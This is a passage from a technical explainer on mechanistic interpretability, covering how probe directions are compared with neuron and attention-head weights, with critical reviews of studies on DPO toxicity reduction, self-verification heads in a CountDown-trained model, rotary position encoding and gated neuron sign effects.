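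They also tried a stricter list, keeping only neurons whose ten most promoted tokens included at least one word GPT-4o judged toxic. This left 59 neurons in GPT-2 medium but only 14 in Mistral, 7 in Llama and 3 in Gemma. The stricter list reproduced 19.7% of the effect in GPT-2 medium and less than 2% in each of the others. So the original result also depends partly on the choice of model, since GPT-2 medium has far more neurons whose most promoted tokens include toxic words.

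### Four groups by alignment and activation

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues used direct feature attribution on every neuron, comparing what it adds to the probe's readout before and after DPO:

$$\Delta_i = \left(a_i^{\text{before}}\, w_{\text{out},i}^{\text{before}} - a_i^{\text{after}}\, w_{\text{out},i}^{\text{after}}\right) \cdot p$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means the neuron contributes less to toxicity after DPO. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of neurons have a positive $\Delta_i$. The rest contribute more, so DPO's net effect on the readout is what remains after two large opposing changes mostly cancel.

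They sorted the neurons with positive $\Delta_i$ by the sign of their alignment with the probe and the sign of their activation before training.

| | Positive activation before DPO | Negative activation before DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights aligned with the probe | TP: added toxicity, now adds less | TN: subtracted toxicity, now subtracts more |
| Output weights opposed to the probe | AP: subtracted toxicity, now subtracts more | AN: added toxicity, now adds less |

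The first explanation covered only the TP neurons most aligned with the probe. In GPT-2 medium, TP contains 6.9% of the neurons with positive $\Delta_i$, while AN contains 50.9% and TN 39.1%, because 87% of the model's neurons have negative average activations. An AN neuron's output weights point away from the probe, so a search for high cosines cannot find it, but its negative activation reverses their direction and the neuron adds toxicity.

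In the other three models, all four groups are of similar size, and they come in matching pairs. TP and AN hold 25.4% and 25.5% in Llama, 28.8% and 28.6% in Gemma, and 29.7% and 29.8% in Mistral. Gated neurons should produce these pairs, because the sign flip that leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged moves it from TP to AN, or from TN to AP. These models therefore effectively have two groups, neurons that add less toxicity than before and neurons that subtract more.

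The toxicity scores in the table below come from a different scoring tool, so GPT-2 medium starts at 0.545. The percentages are shares of DPO's reduction.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most aligned neurons patched | All of TP patched | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 (24%) | 0.407 (41%) | 0.139 (121%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 (3%) | 0.488 (3%) | 0.278 (85%) |
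| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 (2%) | 0.470 (7%) | 0.260 (94%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 (16%) | 0.502 (2%) | 0.138 (117%) |

Patching all four groups beat DPO in GPT-2 medium and Mistral and fell somewhat short of it in Llama and Gemma. The groups' shares are not additive, however. In Mistral, patching 256 neurons affected the score more than patching the roughly 71,000 in TP, so a neuron's effect on the score depends on which others change with it.

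The success of the four groups is also less surprising given that they contain every neuron whose change lowered the probe's readout and none whose change raised it. Patching them therefore pushes the residual stream against the probe direction harder than DPO did. The result confirms that many small changes along this direction can control toxicity. Patching only the neurons whose change raised the readout supports the same conclusion, since it raised toxicity in all four models, to 0.853 in GPT-2 medium. But neither result shows that DPO works mainly by lowering this readout.

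Yang and colleagues also built an editing method on the four groups. It changes the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, up or down according to their group. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2 medium, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, matching or beating DPO in all four models. Tiny coordinated changes are therefore enough to reduce toxicity, but here too we can't learn much about DPO, because the method doesn't use the DPO-trained model.

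For most neurons, the labels "aligned" and "opposed" probably reflect accidental overlap. Yang and colleagues repeated the sorting with three SVD directions instead of one probe and found that 74.7% of GPT-2 medium's neurons aligned positively with at least one direction and negatively with another. They took this as a reason to stay with a single probe. But if each sign were decided by a coin toss, the figure would be $1 - 2 \times (1/2)^3 = 75\%$. Some of the most strongly opposed neurons do seem to have a related function. For example, the output weights of L11.1307 promote mild swear words when reversed.

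### Correct neurons, incomplete explanation

In GPT-2 medium, neurons whose output weights align with the toxicity probe tend to write the toxicity feature, but they contribute only a small part of it.

The 256 neurons still matter far more than their number suggests. They make up 0.26% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium and 0.06% in Mistral, yet patching them reproduced 24% and 16.5% of DPO's effect. Their share of the effect was smallest in Gemma, but it was still more than 20 times their share of the neurons. A search by cosine therefore finds neurons that matter more than average, but it misses most of the writing to the probe direction because the weak contributions of the many remaining neurons can add up to more.

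Alignment with the probe also does not predict which neurons DPO changes. In each model, the correlation between a neuron's cosine similarity with the probe and the shift in its activation was between 0.001 and 0.004, and Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random.

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, a separate group, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), found a similar result. When they removed the 500 most aligned neurons from GPT-2 medium and Qwen3-0.6B, toxicity fell by only 0.08 and 0.04 respectively, but it rose rapidly when they multiplied the positive activations of aligned neurons by ten. An experiment that only amplified the neurons would have made them look like the source of the model's toxicity. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) had already concluded in *GloSS over Toxicity*, an earlier version based on GPT-2 medium alone, that such neurons correlate with toxic output but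 are unlikely to be its structural basis.

Duan and colleagues say that removal had a small effect because combinations of the remaining neurons can reconstruct the toxic directions. That is true but proves little, because the remaining 97,804 output weight vectors in GPT-2 medium almost certainly span all 1,024 dimensions and so could reconstruct any direction. In a more telling experiment, toxicity fell close to zero when the signs of activations throughout the MLP layers were flipped so that every neuron wrote away from the probe direction.

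Many of the first paper's findings still hold. GPT-2 medium has neurons that promote insults and obscenities, and these can be found by matching the probe direction to their weights. DPO makes these neurons less active while leaving their weights almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues had also found that DPO's changes were spread across many neurons. They argued that these changes reduced toxicity by keeping a few toxic neurons from becoming active, but the patching results suggest that most of the reduction does not go through those neurons.

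### A last-layer probe for neurons in many layers

Both groups trained their probes on the last layer and compared them with neurons throughout the model. The best matches in GPT-2 medium are in layers 12, 13, 16, 18 and 19. A layer 12 neuron's output normally stays in the residual stream to the end, so a last-layer probe is a reasonable test of whether a neuron directly pushes the final stream towards toxicity.

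Comparing a neuron's output weights with a last-layer probe is a poor test of whether the neuron writes a feature that later layers use. For example, a neuron in layer 8 might activate when a conversation turns hostile and write to a direction that layer 15 uses to make insults more likely. The layer 8 neuron would contribute to toxicity, but its output weights need not align with the last-layer probe. The search and the vocabulary check are therefore both more likely to pick out neurons that promote toxic words than neurons that represent hostility. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. They found larger reductions in later layers and note that their last-layer probes may be partly responsible.

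Some evidence suggests that the direction changes with depth. Duan and colleagues extracted a toxic direction from each layer's MLP output, using pairs of toxic and harmless sentences. Directions from some neighbouring layers were almost identical, with cosines near 1, but others were much less similar. In the earliest and latest layers, the extracted directions mostly didn't promote toxic words, perhaps because the signal there was weak relative to the noise.

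Methods that don't use output weights find toxicity in other places. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared average activations on toxic and neutral prompts and found that the strongest differences in Qwen2.5 were in MLP layers 1 to 5. Their second, gradient-based method pointed to early layers in TinyLlama and to layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B. Differences in early layers may come from recognising toxic words in the prompt rather than preparing to write them, so they don't contradict the search by output weights.

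Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) avoid several of these problems in *Reading Between the Tokens*, which uses the activations of party-related neurons to estimate how voters with different backgrounds would vote. They trained probes on layers between 50% and 90% of the way through each model, and selected neurons whose output weights had unusually high or low cosines with the probe compared with other neurons in the same layer. Their cutoff lies 2.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles. If the cosines are normally distributed, that is about four standard deviations from the mean, and a layer of 14,336 neurons would produce fewer than one match by chance on average. The selection also includes negative outliers, which a search for the highest cosines would miss.

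They then tested each selected neuron by reversing its contribution to the stream, and kept it only if this usually made the party's name less likely. Scaling up the remaining neurons' output weights significantly raised the score of the party's name on 1,280 non-political questions, such as which ice cream flavour a person would order. Random vectors of the same size had no significant effect. In preliminary experiments, neurons chosen by alignment alone had no consistent effect.

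## Projecting a probe onto attention heads

Attention heads write to the residual stream, as neurons do, and supply much of what neurons respond to. Matching a probe to a head takes more algebra than matching it to a neuron, because a head consists of four matrices rather than a few vectors.

### Why a head has no weight vector of its own

A neuron's input weights are one row of a matrix, and the nonlinear function gives that row a meaning of its own. A head with 128 dimensions also has matrices with 128 rows ($W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$) and one with 128 columns ($W_O$), but nothing nonlinear happens to those rows one at a time. Take any invertible 128 × 128 matrix $M$, and replace $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$. Then

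$$W_O M^{-1} M W_V = W_O W_V$$

so the head copies exactly what it copied before, although every row of $W_V$ may now point somewhere else. Queries and keys have the same freedom. As Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, notes, replacing $W_Q$ with $M^{-\top}W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $MW_K$ leaves $W_Q^\top W_K$ unchanged.

The cosine between a probe and a single row of $W_V$ therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. The subspace that the rows span doesn't depend on this choice, and neither do the products $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$, so these are what to compare with a probe.

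### What a head can write

Everything a head adds to the stream is a combination of the columns of $W_O$. Let $U$ be a matrix whose columns span the same space but have length one and are perpendicular to each other (a QR decomposition of $W_O$ produces it). For a probe direction $p$ of length one, the share of its squared length that lies in the space the head can write to is

$$\|U^\top p\|^2$$

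The square root of this share is the cosine between $p$ and the nearest direction the head can write.

A 128-dimensional head in a 4,096-dimensional stream captures on average 128/4,096 = 3.1% of a random direction's squared length, by the $k/d$ rule. This corresponds to a cosine of 0.18, compared with 0.016 for a single neuron. But the share varies little between random heads, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so the best of 1,024 random heads (the number in Llama-2-7B) would reach only about 4.5%, or a cosine of 0.21. The chance level is higher in narrower models. In Qwen2.5-3B, whose stream has 2,048 dimensions, it is 6.25%, or a cosine of 0.25.

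This measure has two weaknesses. It treats all directions in the subspace alike, though the head may hardly ever write along some of them, and it gives no hint of what makes the head write $p$. To find that out, we can follow the readout back through the OV matrix. At destination position $i$, the head changes the readout by

$$p \cdot \text{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_{OV}^\top p)\cdot x_j$$

The vector $W_{OV}^\top p$ plays the same role as a neuron's input weights. Its dot product with the residual stream at position $j$, multiplied by the attention weight $A_{ij}$, gives that position's contribution to the head's output along $p$ at position $i$. As with neurons, this vector should include the gain from the normalisation step. It can be compared with probes trained on the source positions. Because it is a single vector, the chance cosine falls back to 0.016.

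Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and a head has one, with $W_V = (1, 0, 0)$ and $W_O = (0, 0.8, 0.6)^\top$. The probe $p = (0, 1, 0)$ has a high cosine of 0.8 with the head's write space, but $W_{OV}^\top p = (0.8, 0, 0)$, so what the head writes along $p$ depends only on the first entry of the source vector. If that entry encodes word length, the head turns word length into the feature $p$ represents. A head that only copies a feature from one position to another would have $W_{OV}^\top p$ close to a probe for the same feature at the source.

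The distinction between probe and feature directions matters here too. If a feature with direction $f$ changes at the source and attention stays fixed, the effect on the readout at the destination is $A_{ij}\,p^\top W_{OV} f$. So the probe direction $p$ goes on the left of the OV matrix and the feature direction on the right.

### How a feature enters the attention score

The QK matrix is a bilinear form, meaning that the score is linear in the destination's vector and in the source's. If the destination moves by $a f_q$ and the source by $b f_k$, the score changes by

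$$a\,f_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_j \;+\; b\,x_i^\top W_{QK}\,f_k \;+\; ab\,f_q^\top W_{QK}\,f_k$$

A feature can thus enter on the query side (first term), on the key side (second term), or on both (third term).

On the key side, one can choose a typical destination vector $x_i$ and compute $W_{QK}^\top x_i$. The head uses this vector as its input weights when it scores possible sources for that destination, so the vector can sensibly be compared with a probe. A different destination gives a different vector, and Elhage and colleagues warn that QK weights aren't comparable between different query vectors and that no normalisation is clearly right.

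A feature can have a large projection onto a head's query weights without affecting the head's attention. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the feature has no effect if it adds the same amount to the score of every source.

For a feature on both sides, the number to look at is $f_q^\top W_{QK} f_k$. The two features may be different, and swapping them usually changes the result, since $W_{QK}$ isn't symmetric. If both are random directions of length one, the number has mean zero and standard deviation

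$$\frac{\|W_{QK}\|_F}{d}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, for a head that treats all of its 128 dimensions equally, this is only 0.28% of the highest score that two such directions could reach. Here feature directions belong on both sides, because both describe movements of the stream and the QK matrix does the reading. Researchers often insert probe directions anyway, with the risks described for neurons.

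### Rotary position encoding and normalisation

Most current models make attention sensitive to distance by rotating queries and keys. The method splits a head's dimensions into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. As *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) sets out, the dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on their positions only through the distance between them. A head therefore has a separate QK matrix for every offset $\Delta$:

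$$W_{QK}(\Delta) = W_Q^\top R(\Delta)\, W_K$$

The plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the matrix for offset zero and can be very inaccurate at other offsets. The fastest-rotating pair of dimensions usually turns by one radian per token. If two matching features add 1 to the attention score through this pair when they are on the same token, they add $\cos(3) = -0.99$ when they are three tokens apart. The offset-zero matrix would therefore give this contribution the wrong sign.

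Bento gives a way to measure how serious this is for a given head. It splits the matrix into a static part $W_Q^\top W_K$ and a remainder $W_Q^\top [R(\Delta) - I] W_K$, and averages the remainder's squared size relative to the static part over offsets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the ratio had a rank correlation of −0.55 to −0.74 with how strongly a head behaves as an induction head. The ten strongest induction heads in each model all had ratios in the lowest 7% to 30%. So the static matrix may be a reasonable approximation for heads that match on content. For a head with a high ratio, computing the form at the offsets where the head operates is better. A high ratio shows only that the head could respond to position, not that it does on real text.

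The rotation also limits the choice of axes. According to Bento, a change of axes must now keep each pair of dimensions together, and within a pair only rotations and rescalings leave every $W_{QK}(\Delta)$ unchanged. Individual query and key axes within a pair are therefore still arbitrary. The rotation doesn't affect the OV matrix, which is the same at every offset in ordinary rotary models. *RoVE* (2026) proposes rotating the values too, and analyzing such a model would also require a separate OV matrix for each offset.

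Even with the learned gain folded into the weights, normalisation can also change which source position gets the highest score, because it scales each position differently. For a neuron, this scaling is less of a problem because a positive scale never changes the sign of the input. Some models, including Qwen3, normalise the queries and keys again after the projection. The score is then no longer bilinear, because a feature's effect depends on the magnitude of the rest of the query vector.

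Some models, such as Qwen2.5, also add a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query. The score then contains the term $b_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K x_j$, which doesn't depend on the content of the destination. For this term, the head has a fixed weight vector at each offset, and a probe on the key side can be compared with it directly.

### Composition scores between heads and neurons

A head may influence a probe's readout mostly through neurons in later layers, in which case its own OV matrix need not write anything along the probe direction. Elhage and colleagues measure how strongly an earlier component feeds a later one with a composition score:

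$$\frac{\|W_2 W_1\|_F}{\|W_2\|_F\,\|W_1\|_F}$$

They designed it for pairs of heads, but it also works for a head and a neuron. With $W_1 = W_{OV}$ and the neuron's input weights $w$ in place of $W_2$, it becomes

$$\frac{\|W_{OV}^\top w\|}{\|W_{OV}\|_F\,\|w\|}$$

For a random $w$, this is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, the same as the chance cosine for a neuron. The vector $W_{OV}^\top w$ itself shows what an attended position must contain to raise the neuron's input.

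Composition scores are easy to get wrong. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape, but most pairs of heads in their two-layer model scored far below it, so random weights are a poor baseline for unrelated heads. They later found that a bug had made their published diagram show a different quantity. The corrected diagram still shows the main connection they reported, but it also shows others. For example, two of the heads they studied also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

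Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the score depends too much on the few directions in which a matrix is largest, and that it changes substantially under standard preprocessing of the weights. They compare only the subspaces, by computing $\|U^\top U'\|_F^2$ for one head's write space and another's read space, and use random subspaces for reference. For a single neuron, this reduces to the share $\|U^\top w\|^2/\|w\|^2$. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that drop is an artefact, because selecting pairs that are high on either measure itself lowers the correlation. Even so, the two measures produce quite different lists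 of top pairs, which are the pairs most researchers look at.

### Three heads that stop a model from accepting its answers

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest use of these tools, starting from a probe, then moving to neurons and finally to attention heads. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a game in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, such as 20, 14 and 40 to reach 28. Rewards for correct answers and correct format made the model's reasoning very uniform. It tries one combination after another and marks each with "(this works)" or "(not 28)", so the researchers knew exactly where in the text to look for the verdict.

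They trained a probe on every layer to predict whether the model had found a solution, using 327,680 examples taken just before the verdict. Accuracy usually stayed above 90% after the first few layers. Each probe has one weight vector for "solved" and one for "not solved". In each layer, they selected the 50 neurons whose output weights had the highest cosine with each vector, which together make up 0.9% of all neurons. Comparing neurons with the difference between the two vectors would have been cleaner. The paper doesn't give the cosines, and even with random weights a layer's top 50 would all exceed about 0.06. But many of the selected neurons in the second half of the model promote tokens that fit their vector, such as "yes", "correctly" and "success" for "solved" and "failed" and "not enough" for "not solved".

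Zeroing the "solved" neurons in layers 18 to 36 lowered the average probability of the verdict token "this" from 0.98 to somewhere between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives several figures), but it remained the most likely token. Zeroing the "not solved" neurons as well had a larger effect, partly because inactive neurons still contribute slightly. As with toxicity, neurons aligned with the probe explain only part of the behaviour.

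Lee and colleagues then used attention patterns, not weights, to look for heads that compare the current result with the target. They found 33 heads, out of 576, that put at least 10% of their attention on the target number in the prompt when the model had just reached that number. (An appendix gives the count as 25 but names 29 different heads.) The paper calls them previous-token heads, which usually means heads that attend to the token immediately before, but these attend to an earlier occurrence of the same number.

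To narrow down the list, they scored each of the 33 heads by how well its OV matrix feeds the "solved" neurons. These neurons are gated, so each has two input vectors. Writing $g_i = W_{OV}^\top w_{\text{gate},i}$ and $u_i = W_{OV}^\top w_{\text{up},i}$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Swish}(g_i)\cdot u_i$$

where Swish acts on each entry of $g_i$. The probe itself doesn't appear. It selected the neurons by their output weights, and the score uses the same neurons' input weights. A head scores highly if the content that opens a neuron's gate also makes its up-projection positive.

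The formula is flawed because it depends on the individual entries of $g_i$, which are coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream would change these entries, and so the score, without changing the model. When the entries are small, though, $\text{Swish}(z) \approx z/2$, so the score is close to half the average of $g_i \cdot u_i$, which a rotation doesn't affect. The score also leaves out normalisation, interactions between heads and the layers between head and neuron. Lee and colleagues acknowledge most of these omissions.

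They removed heads in order of this score until verification failed completely. With $N = 200$, this took three heads, all in layer 17: heads 10, 11 and 14. The test used 300 problems that the model had originally solved and verified. Removing either all 33 heads or only these three made the model almost always reject its correct solutions and keep trying new combinations indefinitely. The activations of the top "solved" neurons mostly dropped to around zero or below, which supports the proposed route from heads to neurons. But zeroing the neurons had far less effect than removing the heads, so the heads must also affect verification by other routes.

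As a baseline, Lee and colleagues removed random sets of 33 or three heads, averaging over five draws each. This baseline is easy to beat because random heads come from all over the model and seldom attend to the target number. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) recommends removing the same number of other heads from the same layers, and also removing all heads in those layers to measure the largest possible effect. In one of Xu's small models, removing four selected heads cut accuracy on a retrieval task from about 0.96 to 0.20, while removing four others from the same layer left it unchanged. The CountDown study has no same-layer control for layer 17, where it would be especially useful because groups of eight heads in Qwen2.5-3B share their key and value matrices, and all three selected heads belong to the same group. These heads read the same subspace of the source and differ only in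 their queries and in what they write.

Other rankings of the heads also produced sets that stop verification. Complete failure here includes cases in which the model first rejects a correct answer and later accepts it.

| Ranking | Heads removed before verification failed completely |
|---|---|
| Weight score, $N = 50$ | 15 |
| Weight score, $N = 100$ | 6 |
| Weight score, $N = 200$ | 3 |
| Weight score, $N = 300$ | 12 |
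| Attention to the target number | 8 |
| Similarity of OV matrix to the neurons' average input weights | 17 |
| Similarity of OV matrix to the probe | 17 |

The number three is thus the best result of several attempts, and the weight score is sensitive to how many neurons it includes. The choice of heads looks more robust, since head 14 is in all seven sets and heads 10 and 11 are in six each. If the paper lists heads in order of removal, verification failed completely in all four weight-score rankings as soon as the last of these three heads was removed.

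Comparing the heads directly with the probe, without going through neurons, worked much less well. It took the first 17 of the 33 heads to include all three, and a random order would do that about one time in eight. The heads may write something like "the result equals the target", which later neurons turn into the probe direction. The heads' output would then have little reason to align with that direction.

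The result was weaker in other models. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B before reinforcement learning, with five worked examples in the prompt. Removing the 33 heads still disrupted verification almost every time, at least at first, but removing the three was less effective. The researchers suggest that training strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, again with worked examples. They transferred the old probe with a linear map fitted between the two models' token embeddings. Lowering the attention threshold to 5% gave 552 of 1,920 heads, and the weight score reduced these to 351. Removing those 351 heads mostly caused only partial failures, in which the model marked a correct solution as wrong and then corrected itself. At the original threshold of 10%, complete failures occurred in 0.4% of cases and partial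 ones in 25%. At a threshold of 2.5%, the model stopped following the format. Removing 18% of all heads hardly locates the mechanism, and the self-corrections suggest that this model has other ways of checking an answer.

### Concepts that pass through both matrices

The CountDown study used the OV matrix and took the attention patterns as given. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, tested both matrices, looking for heads that make tokens with a given concept attend to each other and that write the concept back to the stream. They fitted a direction $c_{\text{in}}$ for each concept at the input of the attention layer and another, $c_{\text{out}}$, just after it, and computed for each head

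$$\hat\gamma = \frac{(W_Q c_{\text{in}})\cdot(W_K c_{\text{in}})}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \hat\lambda = c_{\text{out}}^\top W_{OV}\, c_{\text{in}}$$

In models that normalise queries and keys, the two projections were normalised before the dot product. This treats the concept as if it were the only thing in the residual stream.

Their controls are much stricter than those of most neuron searches. They compared each head with 5,000 random directions that had the same covariance as the activations, and required both numbers to be positive and unusually high. To correct for picking the best head in a layer, they repeated the selection for every random direction. They also corrected for the number of concepts and depths. Every concept still had at least one aligned head in each of three models, with a median of six. They picked only one head per depth, so these heads are all at different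 depths, mostly in the first half of the model. Removing aligned heads narrowed the gap between the most strongly active tokens and the rest more than removing heads in random order did.

The published $\hat\gamma$ does not include rotary rotation. In the two language models, Llama-3.2 and a Qwen3 embedding model, it therefore gives the score at offset zero, and the heads might respond to the concept differently when the tokens are further apart.

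*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) makes a similar projection with directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of a labelled probe. Liu and Deng multiply the vector that a feature writes to the residual stream by the query and key weights of every head in the next layer. This shows whether the feature can change what a position attends to or how much attention it receives, even if the feature corresponds to no recognisable token. In Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, the features' involvement in attention peaked in the middle layers. They also normalise each feature vector separately, but they checked how much this affects their rankings.

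### Counting characters with a family of probes

A single direction is sometimes the wrong thing to project. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to compare the number of characters in the current line, $i$, with the width of earlier lines, $k$. A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count. But if a head had a single direction for the count and another for the width, the QK matrix could only multiply them, so the attention score would be proportional to $ik$. It would keep rising with the count instead of peaking when the line is nearly full.

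The model represents the number of characters in the current line along a curve in about six dimensions. To capture this curve, Gurnee and colleagues trained a 150-way classifier for the character count and another for the line width, each with one weight vector per value. They multiplied the count vectors by a head's $W_Q$ and the width vectors by its $W_K$, then computed the cosine of every count-width pair. In what they call a boundary head, each count aligned best with a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A random head in the same layer served as the control. Several boundary heads have different offsets, and together they give a finer estimate of the space left than any one could alone.

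This is stronger evidence than one high cosine, because the same small shift appears across the whole range of counts and widths. It also leads to the prediction that the heads' attention will peak at different distances from the end of the line, and on real text it does. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average activation for one character count with that for another, which changed where the model broke the line. This confirms that the model uses the count, though it doesn't isolate the role of the boundary heads.

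The researchers first tried probing and patching, but made little progress because they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They found the right quantities, and then these heads, by using a map of how learned features influence one another on a single prompt, rather than by searching the weights.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) starts from the heads instead. It contrasts covariances to find the subspaces that a feature occupies in a head's queries and keys, then tests those subspaces by intervening on them. The method has found interpretable subspaces for categories of words in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. It also estimates how many dimensions a feature occupies in a head, which a single probe direction cannot show.

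## When an aligned neuron weakens the feature

A neuron whose input and output weights both match a probe may weaken the feature it detects. Whether it does so depends on the sign of its output weights, the sign of its activation and, in a gated neuron, the state of the gate.

### Two signs in an ungated neuron

Suppose a ReLU neuron's input and output weights each point along the probe direction $p$ or directly against it. The sign of the readout $p \cdot x$ indicates which side of the distinction the residual stream $x$ is on, such as "mine" or "theirs".

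| Input cosine | Output cosine | Active when the readout is | Effect on the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | positive | raises it: strengthens |
| +1 | −1 | positive | lowers it: weakens |
| −1 | −1 | negative | lowers it: strengthens |
| −1 | +1 | negative | raises it: weakens |

The neuron strengthens what it detects if the two cosines have the same sign and weakens it if they have opposite signs. Ranking by absolute cosine ranks all four neurons equally. A search for neurons whose two cosines are both high and positive finds the first but misses the third, which strengthens the opposite value of the feature.

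The cosine between a neuron's input and output weights is a related measure that needs no probe. For the neurons in the table, it has the same sign as the product of their read and write alignments, but real neurons are only partly aligned with the probe. If both alignments are 0.4, they contribute only 0.16 to the cosine, and the other dimensions can easily outweigh that. So a neuron may weaken most of what it responds to and still strengthen the probed feature.

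Unsigned alignment still helps predict the size of an effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares one component's output direction with the input weights of later components, and finds that closer alignment goes with stronger coupling (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). The paper claims only that the weights predict the coupling's magnitude.

### The gate as a third sign

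A gated neuron changes the readout by

$$\Delta(p \cdot x) = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot p)$$

Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28, so each of the three factors can have either sign. Suppose that the feature is present, with $w_{\text{up}} \cdot x = 1$, and that the dot product of the output weights with the probe is 0.5 or −0.5.

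| Gate input | Activation | Change if $w_{\text{out}} \cdot p = 0.5$ | Change if $w_{\text{out}} \cdot p = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| −5 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.02 |

The neuron behaves as its up-projection and output weights suggest when its gate is open, but has a weaker, opposite effect when the gate is slightly closed.

Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that weakens a feature in some contexts and strengthens it in others. The output weights of neuron 9634 in the last layer point away from the word "again", while its up-projection weights point towards it, which suggests that the neuron weakens "again". It often does, for example at punctuation marks where the next word turns out to be "meanwhile" or "instead". But after "once", where "again" is a plausible next word and already weakly present in the residual stream,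 the gate is slightly negative and the up-projection is positive. This makes the activation negative, which reverses the effect of the output weights and makes "again" more likely. This is one hand-picked neuron, but it shows that predicting a neuron's effect from its weights alone can give the wrong sign in an ordinary context.

The two input vectors of a gated neuron are usually close to perpendicular, which might suggest that they detect unrelated things. Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons in which both detect the same concept, and they call this double checking. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with $(1, 1)$. A neuron with both as its input vectors has a strong positive activation only when both dot products are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. If the two vectors were identical, it would be half. A strong positive activation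 therefore indicates the concept more precisely. (If the gate's dot product is strongly positive and the other strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative.)

If a neuron's gate and up-projection weights are perpendicular, the squares of their cosines with any probe direction add up to at most 1. This limits the alignments that a search can find, because a neuron that uses both equally to detect the probed feature can't have a cosine above 0.71 for either.

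### Inactive neurons still write

Small negative activations can have a meaningful combined effect. In the CountDown study, zeroing the "solved" neurons did more to stop the model from accepting correct answers when Lee and colleagues also zeroed the "not solved" neurons. One would instead expect removing the "not solved" neurons to make the model more willing to accept an answer.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the "not solved" neurons are inactive when the answer is correct, but still have slightly negative activations, as many neurons in GPT-2 medium do. The negative sign reverses their effect, so they push the stream towards "solved". The words promoted by neuron 4971 in layer 27 support this explanation. Its output weights promote words such as "inefficient" and "disadvantage", and the same weights reversed promote "successfully" and "smooth". Lee and colleagues zeroed 50 such neurons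 in every layer of the second half of the model, which removed hundreds of these small pushes at once.

The explanation is incomplete because these neurons are gated. A slightly closed gate gives a negative activation only if the up-projection is positive at the same token. If the up-projection is also negative, the activation is slightly positive and the neuron pushes towards "not solved". The explanation therefore holds only if the first case is more common, or larger in magnitude, at the moment of the verdict. Measuring the gate and the up-projection separately on the test problems would show whether it is.

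There is other evidence that models use the negative range. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, removed only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small set of neurons whose inputs are far from normally distributed. This damaged the model's grammar in particular. A control ablation that raised perplexity by the same amount did more harm on tests unrelated to grammar, so the effect isn't just general damage. Removing the negative inputs also became more harmful over training as these neurons emerged.

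### How common opposition is

Kearney's master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (2023), gave an early description of neurons that weaken what they detect. Kearney compared the output weights of each neuron in GPT-2 and GPT-J with the input weights of all neurons in the same layer and the next. The best matches within a layer were much closer than those between layers. Neurons in the same layer can't pass information to each other, because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. Kearney concluded that some neurons erase information from the stream and others preserve it.

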